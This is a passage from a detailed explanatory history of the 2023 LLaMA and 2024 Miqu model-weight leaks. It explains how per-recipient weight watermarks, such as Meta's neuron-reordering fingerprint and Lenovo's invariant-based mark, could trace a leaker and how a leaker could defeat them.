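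Critics of the letter also took it to be about open release. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that it was a threat to open source, and Vipul Ved Prakash, who ran a company working on open models, called it a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology". Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, accepted that people could misuse LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He noted that an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released an even better model, so LLaMA's availability had made little difference to the spread of such systems. All three were arguing about whether people should have access to models like LLaMA, and identifying the leaker would not have settled that.

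Meta does not seem to have published a reply to the nine questions. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". Meta's later *AI safety policies for safety summit* bears on the senators' questions about misuse. It describes testing whether Meta's models could help people produce weapons, and submitting Llama 2 to a public event in Las Vegas where more than 2,500 hackers probed models from several developers. Those tests examined how Llama 2 behaved, so they could not show where copies of the first LLaMA had gone.

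### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

Later in June, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described Meta's plans for a version that businesses could use. Meta still released the Llama 2 weights on 18 July, six weeks after the senators' letter.

The new licence let people use, copy, alter and redistribute the model for free. Anyone redistributing it had to include the agreement and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Meta also prohibited using the model to improve competing language models, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Because of restrictions like these, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objected to Meta's calling the model open source. But the licence allowed far more than the terms of the February research release.

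The Llama 2 licence also removed most of the reason for marking each recipient's copy. It allowed recipients to upload the model to a public site together with the agreement, so such an upload would not have been a leak for Meta to trace.

The leak may have influenced this change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Meta had restricted LLaMA to approved applicants, lost control of it within days and released the next version to almost everyone less than five months later. The leak showed how much outside developers would do with a capable model, since within three weeks they had a popular program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. It also let Meta see what happens when anyone can download its weights, and made further restrictions on the first generation largely pointless.

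Statements by Meta's leaders at the time point to other motives. Zuckerberg presented openness as a commitment to research. The senators noted in their letter that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had said open models were key to the company's commercial success. The Decoder later reported LeCun as saying that Meta's generative AI team, separate from his own research group, had developed Llama 2 and its successors since early 2023. Work on a successor to LLaMA was therefore under way at about the time of the leak, and perhaps before it.

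None of this rules out the leak having influenced Llama 2's release. "Early 2023" could mean before or after early March, and deciding to build a model is different from deciding to publish its weights. Zuckerberg and LeCun had good reason not to credit the leak, since that would have meant praising somebody for ignoring Meta's terms. The leak probably made a broad release easier to justify inside the company, but there is no good evidence that Meta would otherwise have kept Llama 2 restricted.

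If the leak did influence Meta, it did so because thousands of people had the weights and built things with them. They would still have had the weights if a per-recipient mark had identified the source. If a mark had shown that only one recipient leaked the model, Meta might have considered another gated release with stricter checks on applicants. But LeCun was already talking about the commercial value of open models, so Meta would probably have released Llama 2 broadly anyway.

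## October 2023: Meta researchers test a per-user mark on LLaMA

In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2 on terms that let people pass it on, four researchers published a way to trace leaked copies of a language model and tested it on LLaMA. They were Pierre Fernandez, Guillaume Couairon and Matthijs Douze of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and Teddy Furon of Inria, a French public research institute.

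Fernandez and colleagues describe a problem close to the one Meta had faced in March. A provider gives her model to many users, one copy leaks, and she wants to know who received it. The user may have altered the copy, either to hide its origin or just to make it smaller or better at some task. The provider can download the leaked weights and compare them with the originals, but she cannot afford to train a separate copy for each user.

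The method relies on function-preserving changes, which alter the weights without altering what the model computes. Any large network has an enormous number of equivalent sets of weights, and the provider gives each user a different one.

### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input, two neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The output multiplies what it gets from each neuron by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. For an input of 4:

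| | First neuron (in, out) | Second neuron (in, out) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2, 5 | 3, 1 | 5 × 8 + 1 × 12 = 52 |
| Neurons swapped | 3, 1 | 2, 5 | 1 × 12 + 5 × 8 = 52 |
| Only the incoming weights swapped | 3, 5 | 2, 1 | 5 × 12 + 1 × 8 = 68 |

The swapped network gives the same answer as the original for every input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But the file now lists different numbers in each place. The last row shows that the incoming and outgoing weights have to move together.

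Each layer of LLaMA has an attention block, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. The feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, and the provider can put them in any order as long as each neuron keeps its own weights. The provider can also reorder the attention block's heads, which work in parallel. A third option is to reorder the list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer, but the provider must then change nearly every matrix to match. Fernandez and colleagues described this third option but tested only the first two.

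### Rescaling and rotating

Reordering leaves every number intact and only moves it. The other two kinds of change alter the numbers themselves.

Before each block, LLaMA normalizes the numbers passing through it and multiplies each one by a learned factor. The next matrix then multiplies the result by its weights. A factor of 2 followed by a weight of 3 makes a number 6 times as large, and so does a factor of 4 followed by a weight of 1.5. The provider can therefore multiply any factor by any nonzero number without changing the result, as long as she divides the weights that follow by the same number. The tests used a separate random multiplier between 0.1 and 10 for each position in the list of factors.

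Rotation applies to the attention heads. For each token, a head computes two vectors, or lists of numbers, called the query and the key. To set how much one token draws on another, it multiplies the query of the first by the key of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the products. With a query of (3, 1) and a key of (2, 2), the total is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−2, 2), and the total is still 2 + 6 = 8. The total stays the same because it depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotating both by the same amount changes neither.

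The provider builds the rotation into the matrices that produce the queries and keys. In general, she can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix *P* if she also multiplies the key matrix by the inverse of *P* transposed, because the two cancel when the head multiplies queries by keys. The choice of *P* is more limited in LLaMA, which encodes word order by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position. An arbitrary *P* would interfere with these rotations, but an extra rotation of the same pair does not, because two rotations in a plane give the same result in either order. Fernandez and colleagues therefore drew one random angle for each pair.

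The changes that preserve a model's outputs depend on its architecture, so anyone who adopts the method has to work out which ones suit their own model. In his thesis, Fernandez notes that some transformers normalize the queries and keys, which affects how a provider can rotate them, and that the placement of the other normalization steps may affect rescaling.

### Writing and reading the identifier

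With two neurons, the provider could record one bit by leaving them in place for 0 and swapping them for 1. For a real block, she draws up a secret list of 256 random orders in advance, numbered 0 to 255, so that her choice of order records one byte. She assigns each recipient a random byte for every block and puts that block's neurons or heads into the order with that number. For rescaling and rotation, she prepares 256 sets of multipliers or angles in the same way.

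The smallest LLaMA has 32 layers, so two bytes per layer make a 64-byte identifier, far longer than needed to tell recipients apart. Even with 16 orders per block instead of 256, there would be about 10⁷⁷ possible identifiers, which the paper compares to the number of atoms in the universe. The extra length lets the provider recognize the recipient even if most of the bytes are lost. Building error correction into the identifier can also guard against damage. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, groups the Meta method with one that turns a user's ID into an error-correcting code before reordering parts of the model.

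To read the mark, the provider compares the leaked weights with the originals. Suppose the incoming weights in the two-neuron network were 2 and 3, and that the leaked copy has 2.9 and 2.2 because somebody has fine-tuned it. She adds up the squared differences for each possible order:

- original order (2, 3): 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45
- swapped order (3, 2): 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05

The swapped order fits much better, so the bit is 1. In a real model, she applies all 256 orders to the original matrix and picks the one closest to the leaked matrix. Fine-tuning or rounding moves each weight a little, whereas a wrong order pairs most weights with unrelated ones, so over millions of weights the right order gives a clearly closer match. If she has combined reordering, rotation and rescaling, she identifies and undoes them one at a time. Finally, she compares the recovered bytes with every identifier in her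 register and accepts a match if the number of wrong bytes is below a preset limit.

This procedure needs the original weights. The developer has them, but the requirement makes the result harder for anyone else to check. An expert working for an accused recipient would need access to the unmarked model and the secret list.

### The tests on LLaMA

Fernandez and colleagues ran most of their tests on 100 marked copies of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, with four kinds of alteration:

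- They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the weights. Most of LLaMA's weights are much smaller than that, so this would almost certainly have ruined the model, and no leaker would do it.
- They quantized the weights to 3 bits, with eight evenly spaced values.
- They pruned half of the weights by setting the smallest ones to zero.
- They fine-tuned the model for three passes over a set of instructions, with the settings that Stanford researchers had used to make Alpaca, a popular LLaMA variant. They did this to only one model.

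They measured byte accuracy, the percentage of the identifier's bytes that they read correctly. A full reading took about 20 minutes, so they mostly used a fast one that looks at 100 rows of each matrix and takes between 6 and 32 seconds, depending on the kind of change. They reported full readings where the fast one had made mistakes:

| Kind of change | Noise, fast | Noise, full | 3-bit, fast | 3-bit, full | Pruning, fast | Fine-tuning, fast |
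|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 51.4% | 99.6% | 72.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation | 100% | – | 100% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaling | 100% | – | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All combined | 60.8% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the errors came from the shortcut. A developer investigating one leak can spare 20 minutes, so the figures without the shortcut are the relevant ones for LLaMA, and all of them are at least 99.4%. The fine-tuning result is less certain than the others because it comes from one model and one recipe, but it is still plausible, since this kind of fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly.

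In principle the changes don't affect the model's outputs, but in practice they can, because computers store the weights as 16-bit numbers and round after each calculation. Fernandez and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of the marked and original models on 1,000 passages of 256 tokens. The predictions differed 0.20% of the time after reordering, 0.18% after rotation, 0.24% after rescaling and 1.77% after all three. The differences grow with the length of the text, reaching 2.5% for rescaling at the end of 1,024-token passages. A different prediction isn't necessarily worse, and the researchers argue that the new tokens are still likely ones, but they did not test the marked models on questions with right and wrong answers. Reordering alone would be the cautious choice for a developer worried about quality.

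Marking a model with 70 billion weights took 37.1 seconds by reordering, 17.5 seconds by rescaling and 106.0 seconds by rotation, using two processor cores and no graphics processor. The machine needed a lot of memory, 480 gigabytes in this case. Reordering the smallest model took 3.5 seconds, while fine-tuning each copy would take several GPU-days.

### How many bytes have to match

After the noise test, the fast reading got only about half of the bytes right, but it would still have identified the recipient with near certainty because bytes rarely match by accident.

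The largest LLaMA has 80 layers, so reordering gives it an identifier of 160 bytes. If a leaked file has nothing to do with a particular recipient, each byte read from it matches that recipient's byte with a probability of 1/256. On average, fewer than one of the 160 will match. The probability *q* that at least *M* of them match is

q = Σ C(160, j) · (1/256)^j · (255/256)^(160−j), summed over j from M to 160,

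where C(160, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the 160 bytes. Since the provider checks the file against everyone in the register, the probability that at least one of *N* recipients matches by accident is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Fernandez and colleagues write *q* in a more compact form, using a function from statistics called the regularized incomplete beta function, but the value is the same. Here are the results for two levels of damage:

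| Matching bytes out of 160 | One given recipient | Any of 10 recipients | Any of 100,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 3 in a million | about 3% |
| 12 | 1 in 350 billion | about 3 in 100 billion | about 3 in ten million |

Eight matching bytes would be strong evidence for a company with ten early customers. For a company that has handed out 100,000 copies, the chance of a false match would be 3%, which is too high to accuse anybody. Requiring twelve matching bytes would reduce that chance by a factor of about 100,000, and the other 148 of the 160 bytes could still be wrong.

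The paper gives the example of eight matches out of 64 bytes, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ of this happening by chance. It does not state the number of recipients, but the figure is consistent with the 100 copies in the tests. With 100,000 recipients, the probability would be about 2 in 100,000. Eight matches are stronger evidence in a 64-byte mark than in a 160-byte one because fewer bytes could match by chance.

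Meta has not published the number of people it approved for access to the first LLaMA. When it announced Llama 2 in July 2023, it mentioned more than 100,000 access requests (Meta, 2023). That figure counts requests rather than approvals, and it includes requests made during the more than four months after the leak. Far fewer people must have had the model by the first days of March, so 100,000 is a cautious assumption, and the true risk of a false match would have been lower than the risk given in the table.

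The formula assumes that the provider chose the bytes at random. If she had numbered the recipients 1, 2, 3 and so on, their identifiers would agree in nearly every byte, and a little damage could turn one into another. The formula also covers only accidental matches, not mistakes in the register or stolen copies.

### Erasing the identifier

The method's main weakness is that a recipient can reorder the neurons without harming the model, just as the provider can. A leaker who knows the method can randomly shuffle the heads and neurons of every layer in about the time it took to mark them. The provider would then read random bytes, and her register would not help her identify the leaker.

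She could still show that the file was an unauthorized copy of her model. Every neuron in it would have the same weights as a neuron in a different position in the original, and no independently trained model would match that way. But with the mark erased, she could no longer tell which recipient's copy had leaked. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the marks very robust against ordinary changes to a model "but not against a malicious user who knows the method".

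A leaker who erased only part of the mark could still be traced. If the leaker of an 80-layer model shuffled all the feed-forward neurons but forgot the attention heads, 80 bytes of the mark would remain, far more than the provider needs. Fernandez and colleagues recommend combining all three kinds of change so that a leaker who undoes one leaves the others in place. This helps against someone who knows only part of the method. But the full list of changes is short and has been public since October 2023, and a careful leaker could randomize every one of them.

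The Meta researchers also suggest that combining the changes protects against recipients who compare their copies. Guo, Zhu and colleagues disagree in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025). They list the method as resistant to neither reordering nor collusion, and write that the identity information is easy to erase. They were presenting a rival method, but the Meta researchers had already conceded the weakness to reordering.

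Whether colluding recipients can defeat the mark depends on what they do with their copies. If two of them average their weights, the model stops working properly because the neurons are in a different order in each copy. If they take half of the layers from one copy and half from the other, the model works, but the provider should find about 80 matching bytes for each recipient and can name both. However, if they compare the two copies, they can see that the same neurons appear in different positions, which tells them how to erase the mark.

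Later researchers have looked for marks that are harder to remove. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cite the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as reasons to mark each licensee's copy. Their method slightly changes what the model does in response to secret prompts.

### Could Meta have used it in February 2023?

The method would very probably have worked on the LLaMA leak as it happened. Meta had the original weights and could download the leaked ones. Presser's comparison with the files on Meta's server indicates that the leaker had not altered them, so Meta could probably have read every byte of the mark correctly. The leaker had also left a personal download link in the torrent, and someone that careless was unlikely to shuffle the model's neurons first, especially as nobody had yet published the method.

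Meta could have traced the leak from just three layers of the smallest model. Each layer carries its own two bytes, so three layers would have given Meta six, and the chance that all six match any of 100,000 identifiers by accident is less than one in a billion. Three layers take up about 1.2 gigabytes. At the speed Presser first saw, the torrent would have delivered that much in roughly five minutes if Meta had requested those pieces first. Reading the mark would have taken seconds, so most of the delay would have come from noticing the leak.

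Marking the copies beforehand would have been a bigger job, but manageable. Judging by the reported times, reordering all four sizes of LLaMA takes 67 seconds per recipient. If Meta had approved every one of 100,000 requests, one machine would have needed about 77 of the 144 days between the announcements of LLaMA and Llama 2. A few more machines could have handled the rush in the first week.

Meta could have made each copy on request and deleted it after the download, because the original, the secret list and the recipient's identifier are enough to recreate it. This would have avoided storing a separate copy for everyone, which would probably have cost more than the calculation. Meta could also have saved work by marking only the model sizes that a recipient asked for.

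Individual marks are hard to detect by running a single copy, but they would not have stayed secret for long, because comparing two people's files would easily have raised suspicion. Anyone who checked their files against a shared list of checksums, such as the one Walter and Rusnak restored for llama.cpp, would have seen that their copy differed and might have asked why. This would have come too late to warn the original leaker, who acted within about a week of the announcement, but it might have warned others.

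Meta already had the equipment and mathematics for this in February 2023. Uchida and colleagues had considered reordering in 2017, but only as something a mark had to survive. The idea of using the order itself as the mark in a large language model was still missing, as was a test showing that it worked. Meta's researchers published both seven months after the leak. A member of the LLaMA team who proposed per-recipient marks in February would have had to invent the method and test it before the release, so it is hard to fault the company for not having it ready.

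The Llama 2 licence had left Meta with less use for per-user marks by the time the paper came out, and the company does not seem to have announced marking any of its models this way. The method better suited a developer that still gave its weights to a few chosen customers and expected them to keep the files private.

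## January and February 2024: the Miqu leak and Mistral's watermark

Mistral, a Paris company, released some of its models publicly but gave at least one privately to early customers. In late January 2024, that model appeared on Hugging Face.

### The upload

A user called miqudev uploaded the model to a new repository named "miqu-1-70b" on about 28 January, according to VentureBeat. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan.

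miqudev uploaded three versions of one model, all quantized and in the file format that llama.cpp uses. At first, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* contained only the smallest version, at 25.5 gigabytes. miqudev then added one of 41.4 gigabytes and finally one of 48.8. For a model with 69 billion weights, these sizes work out at about 3, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. A 16-bit version would have taken up about 138 gigabytes, but miqudev did not post one.

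The uploader, miqudev, did not name a developer. In *miqu 70b*, the short introduction to the files, miqudev called the model the "first model in the potential series" and wrote that it took prompts in Mistral's format. The uploader also warned users not to change the settings for word positions, because the model could already handle texts of 32,000 tokens.

### How users came to suspect Mistral

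VentureBeat reported that Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". In *Model*, a discussion attached to the Hugging Face repository, users noticed that the model's answers read like those of Mistral Medium, Mistral's commercial model.

None of this proved that Mistral had made Miqu. Anybody can adopt Mistral's prompt format, and somebody else's model trained on Mistral Medium's answers would write in the same style. One user in the discussion suggested that Miqu was such a model. Another passed on a claim that it was a "frankenmerge", a model assembled from parts of existing ones. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because the company had released its previous model, Mixtral, as a torrent.

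The files contained better evidence. In Hugging Face's *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*, a user called Nexesenex examined the number that controls how the model encodes word positions. It was 1,000,000 in Miqu but is usually 10,000 in models descended from Llama 2. Meta's programming model CodeLlama also uses 1,000,000, so Nexesenex compared the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Miqu scored below 4, close to the score of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, while the CodeLlama of that size scored at least 5.5. This suggested that somebody had retrained Llama 2 to handle longer texts. Nexesenex, a French speaker, was also impressed by Miqu's French.

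Outsiders had to work out the model's lineage from such clues because they did not have Mistral's weights. Mistral could recognize the model without any hidden mark by comparing the leaked weights with its own.

### The conversion back to 16 bits

Another user, 152334H, converted the largest of miqudev's files into 16-bit weights before Mistral commented. Featherless AI's *miqu 1 70b sf* gives the date as 30 January. Someone called alpindale had already tried this, and 152334H's *miqu-1-70b-sf* describes the new version as arranged "less wrongly".

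No conversion can undo quantization, although Labonne called the 16-bit file "a good unquantized version". If a weight was originally 0.0137 and the nearest value the quantized file could store was 0.0141, the 16-bit file will also contain 0.0141. One user in the discussion compared the conversion to digitizing a blurry photograph, which makes the picture easier to edit but no sharper.

People wanted the 16-bit version because it was easier to fine-tune. Hugging Face lists 102 derivatives of 152334H's conversion: 13 adapters (small add-ons to a model), 25 fine-tuned models, 14 quantizations and 50 merges, even though 152334H added a licence that forbade merging without permission. To make the larger model in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, somebody stacked three overlapping groups of Miqu's layers. According to Hugging Face, another user quantized 152334H's second conversion again, so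 those weights went from their original precision to about 5.7 bits, up to 16 and back down.

This chain of conversions would have made little difference to tracing the leak, because miqudev's own files were public and Mistral could have read any mark from them. The conversions would have mattered if only a converted or merged version had been public.

### What Mensch confirmed

Mensch responded on X on 31 January, about three days after the upload. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of Mistral's early-access customers had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, which Mistral had distributed "quite openly". He said the company had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with "a few selected customers". The main training finished on the day Mistral released Mistral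 7B, in September 2023.

Mensch therefore confirmed who made the model, which model it was based on, and that it leaked through a customer. He did not name the customer or the employee. He also did not explain what the watermark was, whether each customer's was different, or whether Mistral had used it to find the source. Mistral staff do not seem to have said more in later interviews.

The word "quantised" is ambiguous, because Mistral may have quantized the model before sending it to the customer, or the employee may have done so before uploading it. In the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantizing the model, and another replied that Mistral had shared a quantized version with some partners. The second user gave no source, and Mistral has not confirmed the claim.

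Mensch evidently thought the leaked copy still carried a mark, but Mistral may not have read the mark. If the company marked every copy it sent out, he could have called the leaked one watermarked without checking it.

### How Mistral may have known the source

There are at least five ways in which Mistral could have learned which customer the leak came from:

| How Mistral may have known | What else should be true | Public evidence |
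|---|---|---|
| Each customer's copy had its own mark | Two customers' files would differ | Mensch called the leaked copy watermarked |
| Every copy had the same mark, and there were few customers | Mistral would have had to rule out the other customers | Mensch mentioned "a few selected customers" |
| Only one or a few customers had this version or file format | The leaked files would match what Mistral had sent them | Unconfirmed claims about quantized copies |
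| Access records identified the customer | Somebody had kept logs and checked them | None |
| The customer told Mistral | Somebody at the customer had found out by 31 January | Mensch described the leaker as an employee |

Three days would have been plenty of time to read a per-recipient mark like the one Meta's researchers had published three months earlier. But nothing links Mistral to that method. Mistral may have given out its first copies before the paper appeared, and it would then have had to design its own mark.

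If Mistral sent two early customers the same version in the same format, they could compare checksums to check whether their copies had different marks, as two LLaMA recipients could. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and outsiders cannot make one because only one customer's copy is public.

An ownership mark shared by all copies would have added little, because Mistral could recognize its own model anyway. A different mark in each copy would have been more useful the more customers had the model. A company can contact five customers individually, but with fifty it would need some other way to narrow the search. Mensch's statement leaves the number unclear, since he wrote of "a few selected customers" and also of distributing the model "quite openly". Perhaps Mistral gave the model to few companies but placed few restrictions on them, or perhaps many companies had it.

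The file format could have identified the customer only if Mistral had sent that format to hardly anyone else. This explanation also depends on what the leaker started from. Nexesenex thought miqudev had most probably made the smallest file from 16-bit weights. If so, either this customer had received more than a quantized copy or the leaker had got the full weights some other way. But miqudev never posted a 16-bit version, although many users asked for one, and one commenter guessed that miqudev did not have it.

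Anyone with enough disk space could investigate this further by making a new small file from miqudev's largest one, using the version of llama.cpp that was current in January 2024, and comparing it with the small file miqudev uploaded. If the two were identical, miqudev almost certainly made the small file from the large one and may never have had the 16-bit weights. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because different settings or a different version of the program could also cause it. Nexesenex did make a small file from the largest one, and it had a slightly better perplexity than miqudev's (4.22 against 4.31). But Nexesenex used a newer technique that improves small files, so the comparison does not show how miqudev made the original.

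Mistral's download records, if it kept them, would have listed every customer with a copy, not just the one that leaked it. Hugging Face probably had an email address and some connection data for the miqudev account, but there is no report that it gave them to Mistral. The customer's own network logs might have been more useful, because the three files total about 116 gigabytes and an upload of that size from an office network would stand out. An employee who uploaded the files from home would have left less of a trace.

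The best explanation for what Mensch wrote is that the customer told him an employee was responsible, perhaps after the employee had admitted it. A customer-specific mark, a file format or a download record could have identified the company, but none of them would have shown that an employee leaked the model or that the employee was "over-enthusiastic". Mensch may also have been guessing. If he knew which company the copy came from, an employee was the obvious suspect, and "over-enthusiastic" may have been a tactful way to describe someone who worked for a client.

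Mistral and the customer had therefore probably been in touch by 31 January, but who contacted whom is unknown. Mistral may have read a mark and called the right company, or the company may have recognized the model and called Mistral, in which case the watermark played no part in finding the source. The public evidence fits both accounts about equally well, so Miqu is not a documented case of a watermark tracing a leak.

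### One mark per customer or one per employee

A different mark for each customer would have led Mistral only to the company. If twenty people there could open the files, the company would have had to use its own records to find the employee who leaked them.

To narrow the search to one person's copy, Mistral would have to issue twenty copies, each with a different mark. Making and storing them would be easy, since reordering the neurons takes under a minute per copy and twenty 16-bit copies fit in less than 3 terabytes.

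Individually marked copies would be harder to use than to make. A team normally shares one running copy of a large model, because even the 5.7-bit version of Miqu needs about 49 gigabytes of memory while it runs. Twenty separate running copies would need about a terabyte. It would be more practical to keep one shared copy on a server that most staff can only send prompts to, and to give individually marked files to the few who need the weights themselves, for example to fine-tune them. But the server's administrators could still copy the shared file, and its mark would identify only the server.

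Either Mistral or the customer would also have to keep the register of employees. If Mistral kept it, the customer would have to report everyone who joined or left the team. If the customer kept it, Mistral would need the customer's help to match a mark to a name, much as it does when each company gets only one copy. The customer might be reluctant to help if it feared a claim for breach of contract.

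Individual marks would have been most useful if the employee had denied the leak and the company's logs were poor. If the employee had admitted the leak by 31 January, the marks would have added nothing.

### Why Mistral left the files online

Mensch also responded on Hugging Face, where he opened a pull request titled "Might consider attribution" on the leaked repository. His edit added "Leaked from" to the top of Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, followed by a large M drawn in text characters, apparently Mistral's logo. miqudev accepted the change.

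VentureBeat noted that Mensch had not demanded a takedown, and The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the model. No later demand seems to be public. Hugging Face dates the repository's last update to 4 February, four days after Mensch's statement. In that update, miqudev accepted another user's proposal to add a video to the page. Whoever controlled the account was evidently not under much pressure to delete the files. If it was the employee, neither Mistral nor the employer had forced them to take the model down. But the employee may have passed the files to somebody else, who would have been harder to reach.

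Mistral had several possible reasons to leave the model alone. Mensch stressed its age and wrote that the company had made good progress since. But the model was only about four months old, and The Decoder reported that in the first user tests it matched or beat Mixtral in most cases, and in some it beat even the strongest version of Mistral Medium. Mistral had released that commercial model less than two months earlier, on 11 December, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 1.0* (2023). A free model that performed about as well could have drawn customers away from the company, so its age alone does not explain why Mistral left it alone.

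The missing licence probably limited that damage. In *miqu-1-70b*, a Hugging Face discussion of the model's licence, one user pointed out that the weights were proprietary by default and that people could not legally use them without a licence. Hobbyists could ignore this, but a company that used Miqu instead of paying Mistral would have been building its product on a model it knew was leaked. Mensch's request for attribution did not change that, because he did not offer a licence with it.

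The Llama 2 base would have complicated a takedown. Mistral could have claimed rights only in what it had added to Meta's model, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers weights at all. A dispute might also have raised the question of whether Mistral had given its customers the Llama 2 agreement, as Meta's licence required. But these problems probably mattered little to Mistral. Mensch mentioned the Llama 2 base voluntarily, so he does not seem to have been anxious to hide it, and Hugging Face might well have removed the files at Mistral's request without a legal argument.

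Goodwill was probably more important. Mistral owed much of its reputation to the models it had published for free, and the people downloading Miqu were the ones who used and recommended those models. Many of the comments under Mensch's pull request praised his humour, and one called the affair a big public-relations win. Some users asked for more, including the original 16-bit weights, and one bet a dollar that Mistral would publish them within a week. It apparently never did. The person who made the 103-billion-weight merge credited the company with the "original (unreleased) model" and urged readers to use its newer official ones.

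Mistral may also have concluded that a takedown was pointless. In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral unless miqudev explained its origin. Others replied that they would upload it again or share it as a torrent. Hugging Face also hosted other copies. The account safesign duplicated the repository in *miqu 70b*, and 152334H's conversion was already available when Mensch made his statement.

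A takedown request on 31 January could still have made the model harder to find and more awkward to build on, although people who had already downloaded it could have continued to share it. Hugging Face could have removed miqudev's files, the duplicates and the conversions, and its lists of derived models would have helped Mistral find many of the rest. As with LLaMA, a per-recipient mark would not have helped with any of this. Mensch claimed to know where the leak had come from but left the files up, whereas Meta had sent takedown notices the year before without publicly naming a source.

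Hugging Face still hosted all three of miqudev's files in April 2025, and the repository's discussion pages were online that November. In May 2026, a mirror site's copy of the repository's page had up-to-date instructions for running the model. This suggests that the original was still available, though a mirror can outlast the page it copies. The 103-billion-weight merge was on Hugging Face in August 2026.

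Knowing the source could have made more difference in the first hours, because miqudev uploaded the smallest and worst version first. Nexesenex measured its perplexity at 4.31, compared with 3.84 for a 3-bit version made from the largest file (lower is better). 152334H's conversion also depended on the largest file. Hugging Face could have removed the repository before the larger files arrived, but miqudev could have posted them elsewhere unless Mistral found the leaker. If each customer's copy had carried a different mark, Mistral could have identified the customer from the first file and telephoned them, and the customer might have reached the employee before the other files were online. But Mistral would first have had to notice an anonymous repository that did not name it as the developer, and there is no sign in its later response that it would have hurried.

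## 2024 to 2026: whether a mark survives what happens to leaked weights

If Mistral read a mark from Miqu, it did so from weights that somebody had already quantized. Other users then converted, fine-tuned and merged the model, and people soon quantized and fine-tuned LLaMA too. They made these changes for convenience, so any damage to a mark would have been accidental. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand, because the person doing it can look for a change that destroys the mark without ruining the model.

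By 2026, developers had more kinds of mark to choose from than in October 2023, when Meta's researchers published theirs. Some of the newer marks are in the weights and others are in the model's answers, and a change that destroys one kind can leave the other intact.

### What each change does to a mark

Quantization destroys a mark in the last digits of the weights but is much less of a threat to one in the order of the neurons. How far quantization moves each weight depends on the format. The Miqu files used a block-wise format, which divides the weights into small blocks and stores a separate scale for each block.

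Suppose the weights in a matrix range from −1 to 1 and a 3-bit format represents them all with the same eight evenly spaced values, about 0.29 apart. A weight of 0.03 becomes 0.14. If that weight is in a block whose weights all lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a block-wise format can space its eight values about 0.014 apart, and 0.03 becomes 0.036.

The mark that Meta's researchers tested on LLaMA survived 3-bit quantization with evenly spaced values. If each set of eight values had to cover a whole matrix, that test was harsher than Miqu's format at the same number of bits. A mark in the order of the neurons would therefore very probably have been readable in all three Miqu files, although this is an inference from a test on a different format.

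Converting a quantized file back to 16 bits keeps the rounded values, so it does no further harm to a mark that survived the rounding.

Fine-tuning is more likely to erase a mark in the model's answers than one in the order of its neurons, because new training can overwrite a response that the developer trained into the model.

Merging can mean averaging the weights of two models or stacking layers from one or more models. Averaging weakens a mark that only one of the models carries. Stacking copies whole layers, so a mark that each layer carries separately should survive, although the developer has to work out which original layer each copy came from.

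Reordering a model's neurons defeats Meta's method but cannot affect a mark in the model's answers. It doesn't benefit an ordinary user, so anyone who did it would probably be trying to remove a mark.

### A weight mark meant to survive reordering

Guo and colleagues, at Lenovo Research, tried to mark the weights in a way that reordering would not erase. They began with the products of a model's queries and keys, which function-preserving changes do not alter. The developer calculates these products for a few secretly chosen tokens and uses them as a reference.

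The mark goes into the embedding table, which contains a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The developer picks 50 tokens and shuffles each token's list into a secret order. They then adjust a few numbers in each shuffled list so that multiplying it by the reference, entry by entry, and adding the products gives zero. They undo the shuffle and put the adjusted lists back in the table.

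In a simplified example, the reference is (2, 1, 3) and the shuffled list is (3, 2, −2.5). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 6 + 2 − 7.5 = 0.5, and changing the last number to −2.67 brings the sum almost to zero. If quantization rounds that number to −2.7, the sum becomes −0.1. The secret order still stands out because the other five orders give sums between 1.1 and 10.3 away from zero.

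To read the mark, the developer first compares the leaked embedding table with the original and undoes any reordering. They then calculate the sum for each marked token, using a recipient's secret shuffle and many random ones. A token counts as a match if the recipient's shuffle gives one of the 20% of sums closest to zero. About 10 of the 50 tokens match by chance for a recipient whose copy did not leak, and Guo and colleagues required 30 matches.

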